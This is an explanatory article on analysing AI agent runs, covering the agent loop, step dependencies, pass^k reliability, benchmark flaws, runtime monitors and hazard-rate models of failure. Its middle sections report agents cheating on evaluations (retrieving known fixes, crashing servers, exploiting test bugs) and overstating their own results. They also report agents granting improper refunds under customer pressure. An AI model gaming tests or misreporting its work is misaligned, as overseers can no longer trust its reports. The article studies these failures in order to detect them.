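# Analysing how an AI agent's behaviour unfolds over a run

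## What an agent run consists of and what there is to explain

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a database, a web browser or a command line. It acts, reads the result and acts again, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits. People now give agents work such as repairing software, answering customers and doing research. A run (many papers say "trajectory") is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the end. Runs have grown long. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents such as Claude Code and Codex work for hours or even days. They often fail and recover several times before they reach a result.

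Developers mostly judge a run by its outcome, which is often just pass or fail. Analysing how a run unfolds means working out what happened before that outcome, how the events were connected, where any problem began and whether anyone could have noticed it in time.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model, known as the scaffold, builds a prompt from the user's instruction, standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until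 the model replies with a final message. Codex's requests to the model are stateless, so any information the model uses from earlier steps must be in the prompt.

One pass through this cycle is a step. (Both companies also use the word "turn", but Bolin means everything from a user's message to the final answer, while Anthropic means a single pass.) Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, gives an example in its developer documentation of an agent told to fix failing tests. The agent takes four steps: it runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, and reports that all three pass. The second and third steps contain two tool calls each, so an event, meaning anything in a run whose place in the order can be recorded, can be smaller than a step. Calls that only read can run at the same time.

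A run can also end because the scaffold stops it. Developers can cap the number of steps or the money spent. In Anthropic's example, a cap of two steps would have ended the run before the edit. Without ending the run, the scaffold can also block a tool call before it runs. The model then gets a rejection message as the result and typically tries something else. When the prompt nears the maximum length the model can take in, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary may omit specific instructions from early in the run.

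### A refund that goes wrong

Most of what follows uses a small invented example, in which a back-office agent at an online shop has to settle a complaint. The current refund policy allows 10% of the price for a late delivery, while an older version allowed 20%.

| Step | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the complaint | A parcel came late and the customer wants compensation |
| 2 | Open the refund policy | The outdated version, with the 20% rate |
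| 3 | Look up the order | Late delivery confirmed, price €200 |
| 4 | Compute the refund | 20% of €200 is €40 |
| 5 | Issue the refund | €40 paid |
| 6 | E-mail the customer and declare the task done | E-mail sent, run ends |

The example resembles real test material. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office in which agents settle late-delivery claims. One of several traps is an outdated policy among the documents. The failed runs they kept for study average 66 steps, so the six-step example is much shorter.

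Whether a run counts as a failure depends on what is checked. In this run, the shop paid €20 too much, but the customer has money and an e-mail, and the ticket can be closed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains a sample refund task that checks the ticket's status, the refund's status and the amount, which must be at most 100. A €40 refund passes all of these checks. The run would probably also pass the check that the agent's answer is based on the policy it fetched, because the agent did use that policy, even though it was the wrong one. The agent would fail the sample task because it never verified the customer's identity, not because it refunded too much.

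Suppose the check does compare the amount with the current policy, and the run fails. The table shows the order of events only because somebody stored it. Finding out which steps depended on which, and which of them mattered, takes more work. Opening the old policy, applying its rate and paying the money are all candidates. A shop owner will also want to know whether anything could have stopped the payment at step 5. Another question is what happened inside the model when it read the old policy, and whether it registered the version at all.

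### Notation, and why the same start gives different runs

Canale and Soulis write a run as

(a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_T, o_T)

where a_t is the agent's action at step t, o_t is the observation that comes back (usually a tool's result) and T is the number of steps. A check at the end yields the outcome y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In the refund run T is 6, a_2 is the opening of the policy, o_2 is the text of the outdated version, and y is 0.

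The action at each step is a random draw. Let h_t be the history before step t: the instruction plus all actions and observations up to o_(t−1). The model then defines a probability for every possible next action, and the agent's action comes from that distribution:

a_t ~ π(· | h_t)

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy in the reinforcement learning sense, which is unrelated to the shop's refund policy. If q(o_t | h_t, a_t) is the probability that the environment returns o_t, the probability of a whole run is the product of π(a_t | h_t) · q(o_t | h_t, a_t) over all steps from 1 to T. Both the model and the environment can therefore introduce randomness. Canale and Soulis made every tool deterministic, so two continuations from the same point can differ only because of the model. The formula assumes that the model works from all of h_t, but after compaction a summary replaces the older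 part.

Because each draw goes into the history for the next one, small differences can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, running each combination of model, scaffold and setting ten times per task. Two runs on the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. For one model, the median divergence came at the fifth token (a token is a word or piece of a word). Setting the temperature to zero, which should make the model always choose the most likely token, delayed the median only to token 56, because tiny numerical differences in how servers process requests can change which token is chosen. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run searched a single file, and the other searched a whole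 directory. The first put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded.

A single failed run is therefore one sample from many possible runs. The refund agent opened the old policy in this run, but the shop cannot tell from one run whether it does so every time or once in fifty.

### Three viewpoints on the same step

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, distinguishes the positions of the agent, the monitor and the analyst, which are easy to confuse. The agent acts on the text it has received and produced so far. The monitor, which may be a program, another model or a person, judges the run while it is under way. If it checks tool calls before they are executed, it has the same text as the agent, plus the action the agent proposes. The analyst works afterwards from the event log, the stored record of the run's inputs,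 steps and outputs, and so has everything that came later too. The analyst may also have information that was never in the run. In Huang's study of simulated telephone support, four of the twenty rules he checked relied on data about the customer's fault that the agent never received.

At step 5 of the refund run, the agent has the complaint, the outdated policy, the order and the figure of €40. A monitor has all of this and the pending payment. If the policy page has no date, the same five steps could have occurred in a shop where the 20% rate is still valid and the payment would be right, so the monitor can only guess unless it has access to the current policy. Huang proves more generally that if two situations look the same from some viewpoint but call for opposite verdicts, no check confined to that viewpoint can be correct on both. If the page does have an expiry date, both the agent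 and the monitor had evidence that the policy was outdated.

Huang gives an example of the latter. In 30 of 456 telephone-support runs, the agent broke the rules by restoring a customer's line after receiving a record showing that the contract had ended. The text contained everything a monitor needed to detect this. When Huang ran the recorded tool calls through a simple gate, a program that refuses forbidden calls, it rejected all 30.

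The viewpoints matter for blame as well as for prevention, because an analyst who knows the ending can easily fault an agent for missing something it had no way to find out. They also matter for reading a log when a monitor can intervene, because proposing a call and executing it are then separate events. If a gate had refused the €40 payment, step 6 would not have happened as recorded, and the log doesn't show what the agent would have done instead.

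Canale and Soulis tested models in both outside positions, analyst and monitor. As analyst, a model received the whole failed run and was told that it had failed. As monitor, it saw the run so far and each irreversible action before execution, without knowing how the run would end. Three of the four models compared did about equally well in both roles, within the study's fairly wide margins, and the fourth did clearly worse as a monitor.

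### Came before, was used by, made a difference to

Three different relations can hold between two steps, and much confusion about failed runs comes from taking one for another.

Temporal order is the simplest. Step 2 came before step 3, and the time stamps in a log are enough to establish it.

A step depends on an earlier one if it uses something the earlier one produced. Step 4 used the rate from step 2 and the price from step 3, and step 5 used the amount from step 4. But step 3 took the order number from the complaint and nothing from the policy, so the agent could have looked up the order before opening the policy without changing the rest. A list of steps in sequence doesn't show that these two could be swapped. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a recorded sequence as one of the orderings that the dependencies permit, and infers those dependencies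 from noisy sequences. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of steps have a fixed order and others have none. A complication specific to language models is that the text of the old policy was already in the prompt at step 3, so it could have influenced the lookup even though the lookup used no data from it.

Causal effect involves a comparison with something that did not happen. A step made a difference to the outcome if a different action there would have changed the chance of success. For an alternative action a′ at step t, the effect is

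P(y = 1 | h_t, a′) − P(y = 1 | h_t, a_t)

where the history stays fixed, the analyst sets the action deliberately, and the same agent continues on its own from there. Both terms are probabilities because the continuation is random: even after the original action, a second try might come out well.

A step can depend on an earlier one without that dependency affecting the outcome. If the outdated version had also said 10%, step 4 would have used it in the same way without causing harm. An omission can also affect the outcome, and the most important fact about the refund run may be that the agent never opened the current policy. Such an omission leaves no event in the log and no dependency to trace, but Canale and Soulis found that making an agent read something it had skipped often rescued a failed run.

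A run does not always have a single step that mattered. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, and they accept a repair at either point. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, is stricter. In his example, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund, and he thinks it is wrong to blame the payment, because the payment only carries out a decision made one step earlier. The disagreement is partly about what kind of change one has in mind. In the invented run, forcing a payment of €20 at step 5 fixes the outcome. Letting the model choose again at step 5 probably does not, since everything in its prompt points to €40. Letting it choose again at step 2 might, if it sometimes opens the right version.

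The order of events in a run does not by itself show what caused what. Bjarnason and colleagues describe the small difference in wording between the two software runs that diverged at token 94 as cascading into opposite outcomes. This is plausible, because each token affects the probabilities of the next. But the two records show only that the wording differed first and the outcomes differed later, with many other chance choices in between. Testing whether the wording was responsible would require restarting from each version many times and comparing the success rates. Language models also mistake order for causation. In an experiment in *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (2026), a model instructed to arrange events chronologically sometimes took an earlier event for the cause of a later one. A new instruction to demand an explicit causal link improved its performance on trick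 questions by 8.2 percentage points but worsened it on questions about order by 4.25 points.

### Four kinds of evidence

Capability evaluations, which run an agent on a set of tasks and score the outcomes, would show how often the refund agent pays the wrong amount, if the score measures what it should. Event logs show the steps the agent took to reach each outcome and many of the dependencies between them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report, among other findings from logs, that agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, but they warn against drawing causal conclusions from logs without an experiment. Runtime monitoring shows whether a mistake can be recognised before the money is sent, and how many harmless actions or runs a monitor would also flag.

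Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, addresses questions that the text of a run leaves open. In one of Huang's telephone-support runs, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, told the customer so, and then sold a data top-up that would have been justified only if the data had run out. The log shows the contradiction but does not explain the sale, and Huang's method makes no claim about what the model internally believed. To investigate that, one has to look at the activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, and preferably change them. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment on two Llama-3 models, using a memory task that involved no agent. Removing or amplifying one pattern in the activations substantially changed how accurately the models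 recalled the order of events. For the refund run, one could similarly look for a trace of "this policy is out of date" in the activations after step 2, strengthen it, and see whether the agent still computes 20%.

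## What pass-or-fail scores reveal and miss

Most readers have probably seen capability evaluations reported as percentages in a table. Each percentage comes from a set of tasks, a grader that assigns an outcome to every finished run, and a rule for averaging the outcomes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with its graders.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service benchmark that many later studies use, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent, while the agent has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with the one that the correct changes would have produced, and searches the agent's messages for required facts. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and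 hear how much two options would save. The agent passes if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". Software benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead run hidden tests on the agent's code. Some tests pass only if the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the program still works, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains.

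By design, both graders ignore how an agent reaches a result, because many sequences of steps can lead to the right one. In the refund run, such a grader would check for a €20 payment and fail the agent for paying €40. It would give the same zero to an agent that paid €4,000 or to one that stopped at step 1.

### One attempt and many

The usual headline figure is the single-run pass rate, averaged over tasks. A shop that handles thousands of complaints also needs to know whether the agent succeeds every time. For this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If p_i is the chance of success on task i, pass^k is the average of p_i^k. Three imaginary agents with the same single-run rate show why the order of averaging and multiplying matters:

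| Chance of success on each task | Single-run rate | pass^5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% on every task | 80% | 33% |
| 100% on half of the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 54% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

Raising the single-run rate to the fifth power therefore gives only a lower limit, which equals the true value only when all tasks are equally hard for the agent. Evaluators don't know p_i in practice, so they run each task n times, count c successes, and compute C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. With 16 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, this comes to 4,368/15,504, or 28%. Computing 0.8^5 from the task's observed rate instead would overstate reliability on average.

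Real agents differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, and 20 attempts at each, resetting the database every time so that no attempt could affect the next. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks that it solves every time. Kimi-K3's figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. *SEATauBench* (2026) measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the single-run rate. With k = 20, this ratio is 0.71 for Opus 5 and 0.31 for Kimi-K3.

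A related figure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the same study, Qwen3.8-27B reached 89.4% on pass@20 but only 10.9% on pass^20, so it solved most tasks at least once in 20 attempts but few of them every time. pass^k is still an average over tasks, and *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that it can hide an agent becoming more reliable on some tasks and less reliable on others.

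### Three inferences from a score

A company that chooses an agent by its score assumes that the score reflects the ability being tested, that this ability carries over to real work, and that an agent able to do the work will do it safely. Kirgis and colleagues treat these assumptions separately and classify the ways they fail as problems of internal validity, external validity and safety evaluation. They developed this classification by reading hundreds of public logs and comparing the problems they found with those that evaluation organisations had reported.

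Scores are too high when an agent gets the answer without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old logs from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On one hacking benchmark, agents had found published solutions online. On another, they had crashed the target server with a flood of requests instead of exploiting the flaw the task specified. Successes obtained this way appeared in 4.8% of the logs. The other rates were 0.3% or lower, and all the rates are lower bounds. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found a much higher rate. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The two studies differ in model, benchmark and what they count, so they don't give a general rate of cheating. When Cursor closed off the code's history and restricted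 internet access, scores dropped sharply, which is better evidence than the logs alone that retrieving known fixes had raised them.

The people who submit agents can also leak answers. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark that tests work at a command line. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* names one company that stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and another that uploaded the test files, which the second company says was an accident. The benchmark now requires logs for every passing run.

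An agent can attempt a shortcut without raising its score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked sometimes tried prohibited routes in hacking tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI staff manually reviewed the transcripts before publishing capability results so that such attempts would not inflate the results.

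Faults in the test can also make agents look worse than they are. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failures, and one in which installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%. A scoring bug in another benchmark understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. Such faults are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 that found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 57% of the defective tasks, the grader did not match the instructions. One grader, for example, required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, although the instructions did not say so. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a web page or a software version, had changed since the task's release, and 29% had unsuitable limits on time or computing power (a task can have several defects).

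A correct score may still be a poor guide to real work. In the same audit, changing the scaffold while keeping the OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the agents had been short of time. A company with different limits would get different results. Graders also leave out much of what users want. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

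### Correct results with harmful steps

Agents can get every result right and still act unsafely. In one experiment in *SINGED* (2026), all 180 runs produced the correct output, but 27 also set off a forbidden side effect. In one example, four agents returned the same correctly redacted file, but two of them had used a counterfeit tool even though they had seen that it sent an extra web request.

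Yao and colleagues conceded in 2024 that passing might be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can issue a return without the customer's explicit consent and still leave the right database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often passing runs on τ-bench have faults like this. GPT-5 judged whether the agent in each run followed the policy, stated it correctly, reported data accurately, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A pass counted only if the run met all six criteria, and 27% to 78% of passes did not, depending on the model and domain. GPT-5's own pass^4 on retail tasks fell from 58% to 24%. Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail by 68% to 61% under the original scoring, but trailed it by 16% to 27% under the stricter scoring.

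GPT-5 was therefore both the judge and one of the models tested, but the researchers read all 131 airline cases themselves and confirmed about 95%. A bigger reservation is that the test treats all breaches alike, so misstating a rule disqualifies a run just as making an unauthorised payment does. Many breaches are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found that the most common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

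Cao and colleagues call a run that passes despite breaches a corrupt success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) distinguishes this from a false success, in which the agent says it has finished the task but the grader marks it as failed. The refund run is a corrupt success if the grader ignores the current policy and a false success if the grader applies it.

### The τ-bench Airline study

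Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluations came from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), and all used the same simple scaffold.

The researchers first looked for tasks where fewer than 5% of runs passed, and for tasks where the more capable models did relatively worse. Either pattern suggests that the task may be flawed. They used the logs from these tasks to write instructions for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge received the full log, the policy and the answer key. Before blaming the benchmark, it had to check that the agent had not clearly violated the policy or disregarded the customer's wishes. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

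The researchers found 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer. The other eight had errors in the database or the grading, including a tool meant to upgrade a passenger's cabin that changed only the price. When the researchers left these tasks out, the average pass^5 across the models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They say the benchmark under-elicited the agents' capability by nearly 50% because the original figure is about half the corrected one.

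The two averages imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. This is consistent with tasks that a correct agent cannot pass, but it is also partly a result of the method, because the search began with tasks that agents failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whatever the reason for the failures. The rubric was applied only to failed runs, so it couldn't find tasks that let wrong runs pass. Cao and colleagues found that this can happen when the simulated customer ends the conversation before the agent can carry out a wrong action. The doubling shows that the original score was badly off, but accurately measuring what the agents can do would require repairing the 25 tasks and running the agents again.

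The verdicts on individual tasks are also less certain than the total suggests. A team at Amazon had independently checked the same benchmark by hand and flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. Of the model judges, GPT-5 found 92% of the 25 and Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but 34% of the tasks GPT-5 flagged and 27% of those Sonnet 4.5 flagged were sound by the researchers' manual standard.

In the second half of the study, Kirgis and colleagues examined whether agents with good scores can withstand customers who press for something the policy forbids, as the simulated customer does in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. A model judge counted how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The grader fails a run with an improper refund because the refund changes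 the database, but the score doesn't distinguish failures that give money away from those that only leave a customer unserved. Kirgis and colleagues expect the models that give in more often to fail catastrophically with real customers. Thirteen simulated tasks are weak evidence for such a strong forecast, but they are a good reason to test for such failures.

### Why evaluators keep using scores

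A database comparison takes almost no time and gives the same answer whoever runs it, so developers cannot accuse the judge of bias. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose this design, accepting slow, careful work on each task to make grading fast and objective. Scores also let people compare agents and track progress over years, for instance through time horizons, which express ability as the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Flawed tasks may affect comparisons less than expected. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that after Terminal-Bench was repaired, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means identical order). The reversal that Cao and colleagues found came from adding new requirements, not from fixing faulty tasks.

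Kirgis and colleagues argue that somebody has to look at what agents did, because nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks with capable agents. They accept that, in theory, evaluators could instead deal with bad tasks and open loopholes by building better benchmarks. Recent experience supports their argument. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too. A task that was sound at its release can also break later, as many in Terminal-Bench did.

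Better graders catch some harm that a simple check of the requested result would miss. Li, Ko and colleagues' graders, for example, fail a run for any extra change to the records. But reading a private file or skipping a confirmation doesn't change a database, so an evaluator who cares about such steps needs a record of them, however good the final check is.

### Scoring progress and conduct

Several evaluations now score what happens before the end of a run, most simply by giving partial credit. Some benchmarks mentioned in *DynSTEER* (2026) take snapshots of the environment during a run and award points for what the agent has achieved so far. This distinguishes a refund agent that found the right policy but miscalculated from one that never opened the complaint. Partial credit is most useful on hard tasks, where nearly all runs fail. *DynSTEER* also points out a danger in comparing the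 agent's steps with a single reference solution. A strict comparison would take points off the refund agent for harmlessly swapping steps 2 and 3.

*DetourBench* (2026) avoids this by calculating the smallest number of actions that can solve each task and comparing agents' runs with that minimum. In one experiment, the researchers removed a sentence that pointed agents to a useful view of the data but left the view available. The success rate fell by 41 percentage points. A pass rate would not show how the successful runs changed. Where agents succeeded both with and without the sentence, removing it lowered their score against the minimum from 0.76 to 0.64, and they read about three times as many records outside the task's scope.

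Other evaluations score the agent's conduct. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) distinguishes between unsafe completions, needless refusals, and runs that stopped for technical reasons. Across 13 models, no single ranking described safety well, and some unsafe outcomes came only after several safe steps. *GroundEval* (2026) doesn't need a model judge because it applies fixed checks to the recorded steps, such as whether the agent had access to the evidence it relied on.

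Open-ended research may have no correct answer to compare an agent's result with. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) therefore score how the agent treats evidence, without looking at the result. A model extracts the agent's claims and actions from the log, each with a verbatim quotation that a program verifies. The program then calculates how often the agent took the opportunities it had, such as the share of launched experiments whose results it read and judged (30 of 62 in one run). Applying the method to 119 existing runs showed that agents overrate their own work. Where logged results allowed a check, only 16% of the improvements claimed in one benchmark and 29% in another were real.

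The method also flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which a benchmark's auditors had found cheating. It flagged 23 of the benchmark's 91 runs, partly because it counts practices the auditors did not rule on, such as keeping the luckiest of several reruns. The method has weaknesses that a database check does not. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 out of 1 for its experiments, and Shi and colleagues attribute such low scores to logs that leave out the model's reasoning. Scoring one run also took a median of 652 calls to the judge model.

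Some questions about how an agent behaves can be answered without defining success. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, changing what the agent remembered about its user while keeping the search results fixed. A stored preference for a publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. Only the memory differed between conditions, so Hagar can attribute the shift to it.

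## Does the risk of failure rise or fall during a run?

A shop that gives its agent longer and longer tasks would like to know when the agent is most likely to fail. If most failures began in the first few steps, staff could check only those. If mistakes built up over the run, the agent would need more supervision the longer it worked.

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something fails, uses two quantities to describe failure during a run. The survival curve S(t) is the share of runs that have not failed by point t. The hazard is the chance that a run fails at a given point if it has not failed before. If 10 of 100 runs fail at the first step and 9 of the remaining 90 fail at the second, the hazard is 10% at both steps, even though fewer runs fail at the second. Much of the debate about whether an agent's hazard rises or falls relies on data that METR,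 a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collected to measure something else.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimates the times for the rest. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for models such as OpenAI's o3 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

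Agents' time horizons soon became too long for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

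In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on new tasks that call for judgement. When models had to design evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

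A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knows it would need less time. Most of the tasks in the version before the update are software problems that a program can grade, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. The horizon can also depend on how evaluators treat cheating, as it did when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies.

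*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the horizon greatly overstates what agents can do in real research. On METR's tasks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time at a length of about four hours. The essay uses internal company data to estimate the corresponding length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine at Google. Part of the gap arises because task length depends on who is timed, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster than the people METR times.

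### Ord's half-life

METR's curves show that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation, a constant hazard. Under this model, if task length is measured by how long a human would take, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next minute of the task, however much it has already completed.

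Let h be the 50% horizon. An agent gets through the first h minutes of a task half the time. Under a constant hazard it gets through the next h minutes half the time as well, so it completes a task of length 2h in 25% of runs and one of length 3h in 12.5%. In general,

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. The 80% horizon is the length t at which 2^(−t/h) equals 0.8, so t = h · log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322h, about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

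Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. If that is right, agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The constant-hazard model fitted the 2025 data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise. The model fitted people less well, since they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where it predicts less than 1%.

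The same data also fit an explanation in which human time measures a task's difficulty. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares an attempt at a task to a chess game between the agent and the task, with human time as the opponent's strength. In the simplest version, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Under this explanation, a two-hour task is harder than a one-hour task, but the risk of failure does not accumulate minute by minute.

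### The case for a falling hazard

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026, after another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ (kappa) sets the shape. When κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when κ is above 1, it rises. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have convinced Ord. But κ was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that the hazard "systematically" declines.

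For a shop the difference is large. If κ is 0.6, an agent completes a task twice as long as its 50% horizon in 35% of runs, where a constant hazard would give 25%. In exchange it is less reliable on short tasks, and its 99% horizon shrinks from a seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than a thousandth. Even that figure is shaky. The curve METR uses is a log-logistic one,

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls. It fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, yet it predicts a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord's advice is to treat the 99% horizon as deeply uncertain.

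On a quite different set of tasks, success also falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length should square the success rate, which would give about 21% for the longer tasks. In March the agents completed 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, compared with a prediction of about 5% for the longer ones.

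### Why the curve cannot settle it

An agent might face equal numbers of harder and easier tasks at every length, with a half-life of one hour on the harder tasks and nine hours on the easier ones. The hazard is constant throughout each task.

| Task length | Success on harder tasks | Success on easier tasks | Pooled success | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
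| 1 hour | 50.0% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| 2 hours | 25.0% | 85.7% | 55.4% | 22.3% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 79.4% | 45.9% | 17.0% |

The failure rate in the pooled column drops from 28.7% to 17.0%, even though no task's hazard falls. Runs on harder tasks fail sooner, so the surviving runs are increasingly on easy tasks. Harder tasks make up half of the runs at the start, 35% of the survivors after one hour and 23% after two. An analyst who saw only the pooled column would wrongly conclude that the agent gets safer as a run goes on. Demographers have long known this effect in human populations, where frail people die first and ageing seems to slow down among the survivors. They call the hidden difference between individuals "frailty".

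Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In METR's data, the differences between tasks are large. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only 3% of tasks.

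Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved how little the pooled curve can say. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty Z, and the agent's chance of success on a task of length t is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

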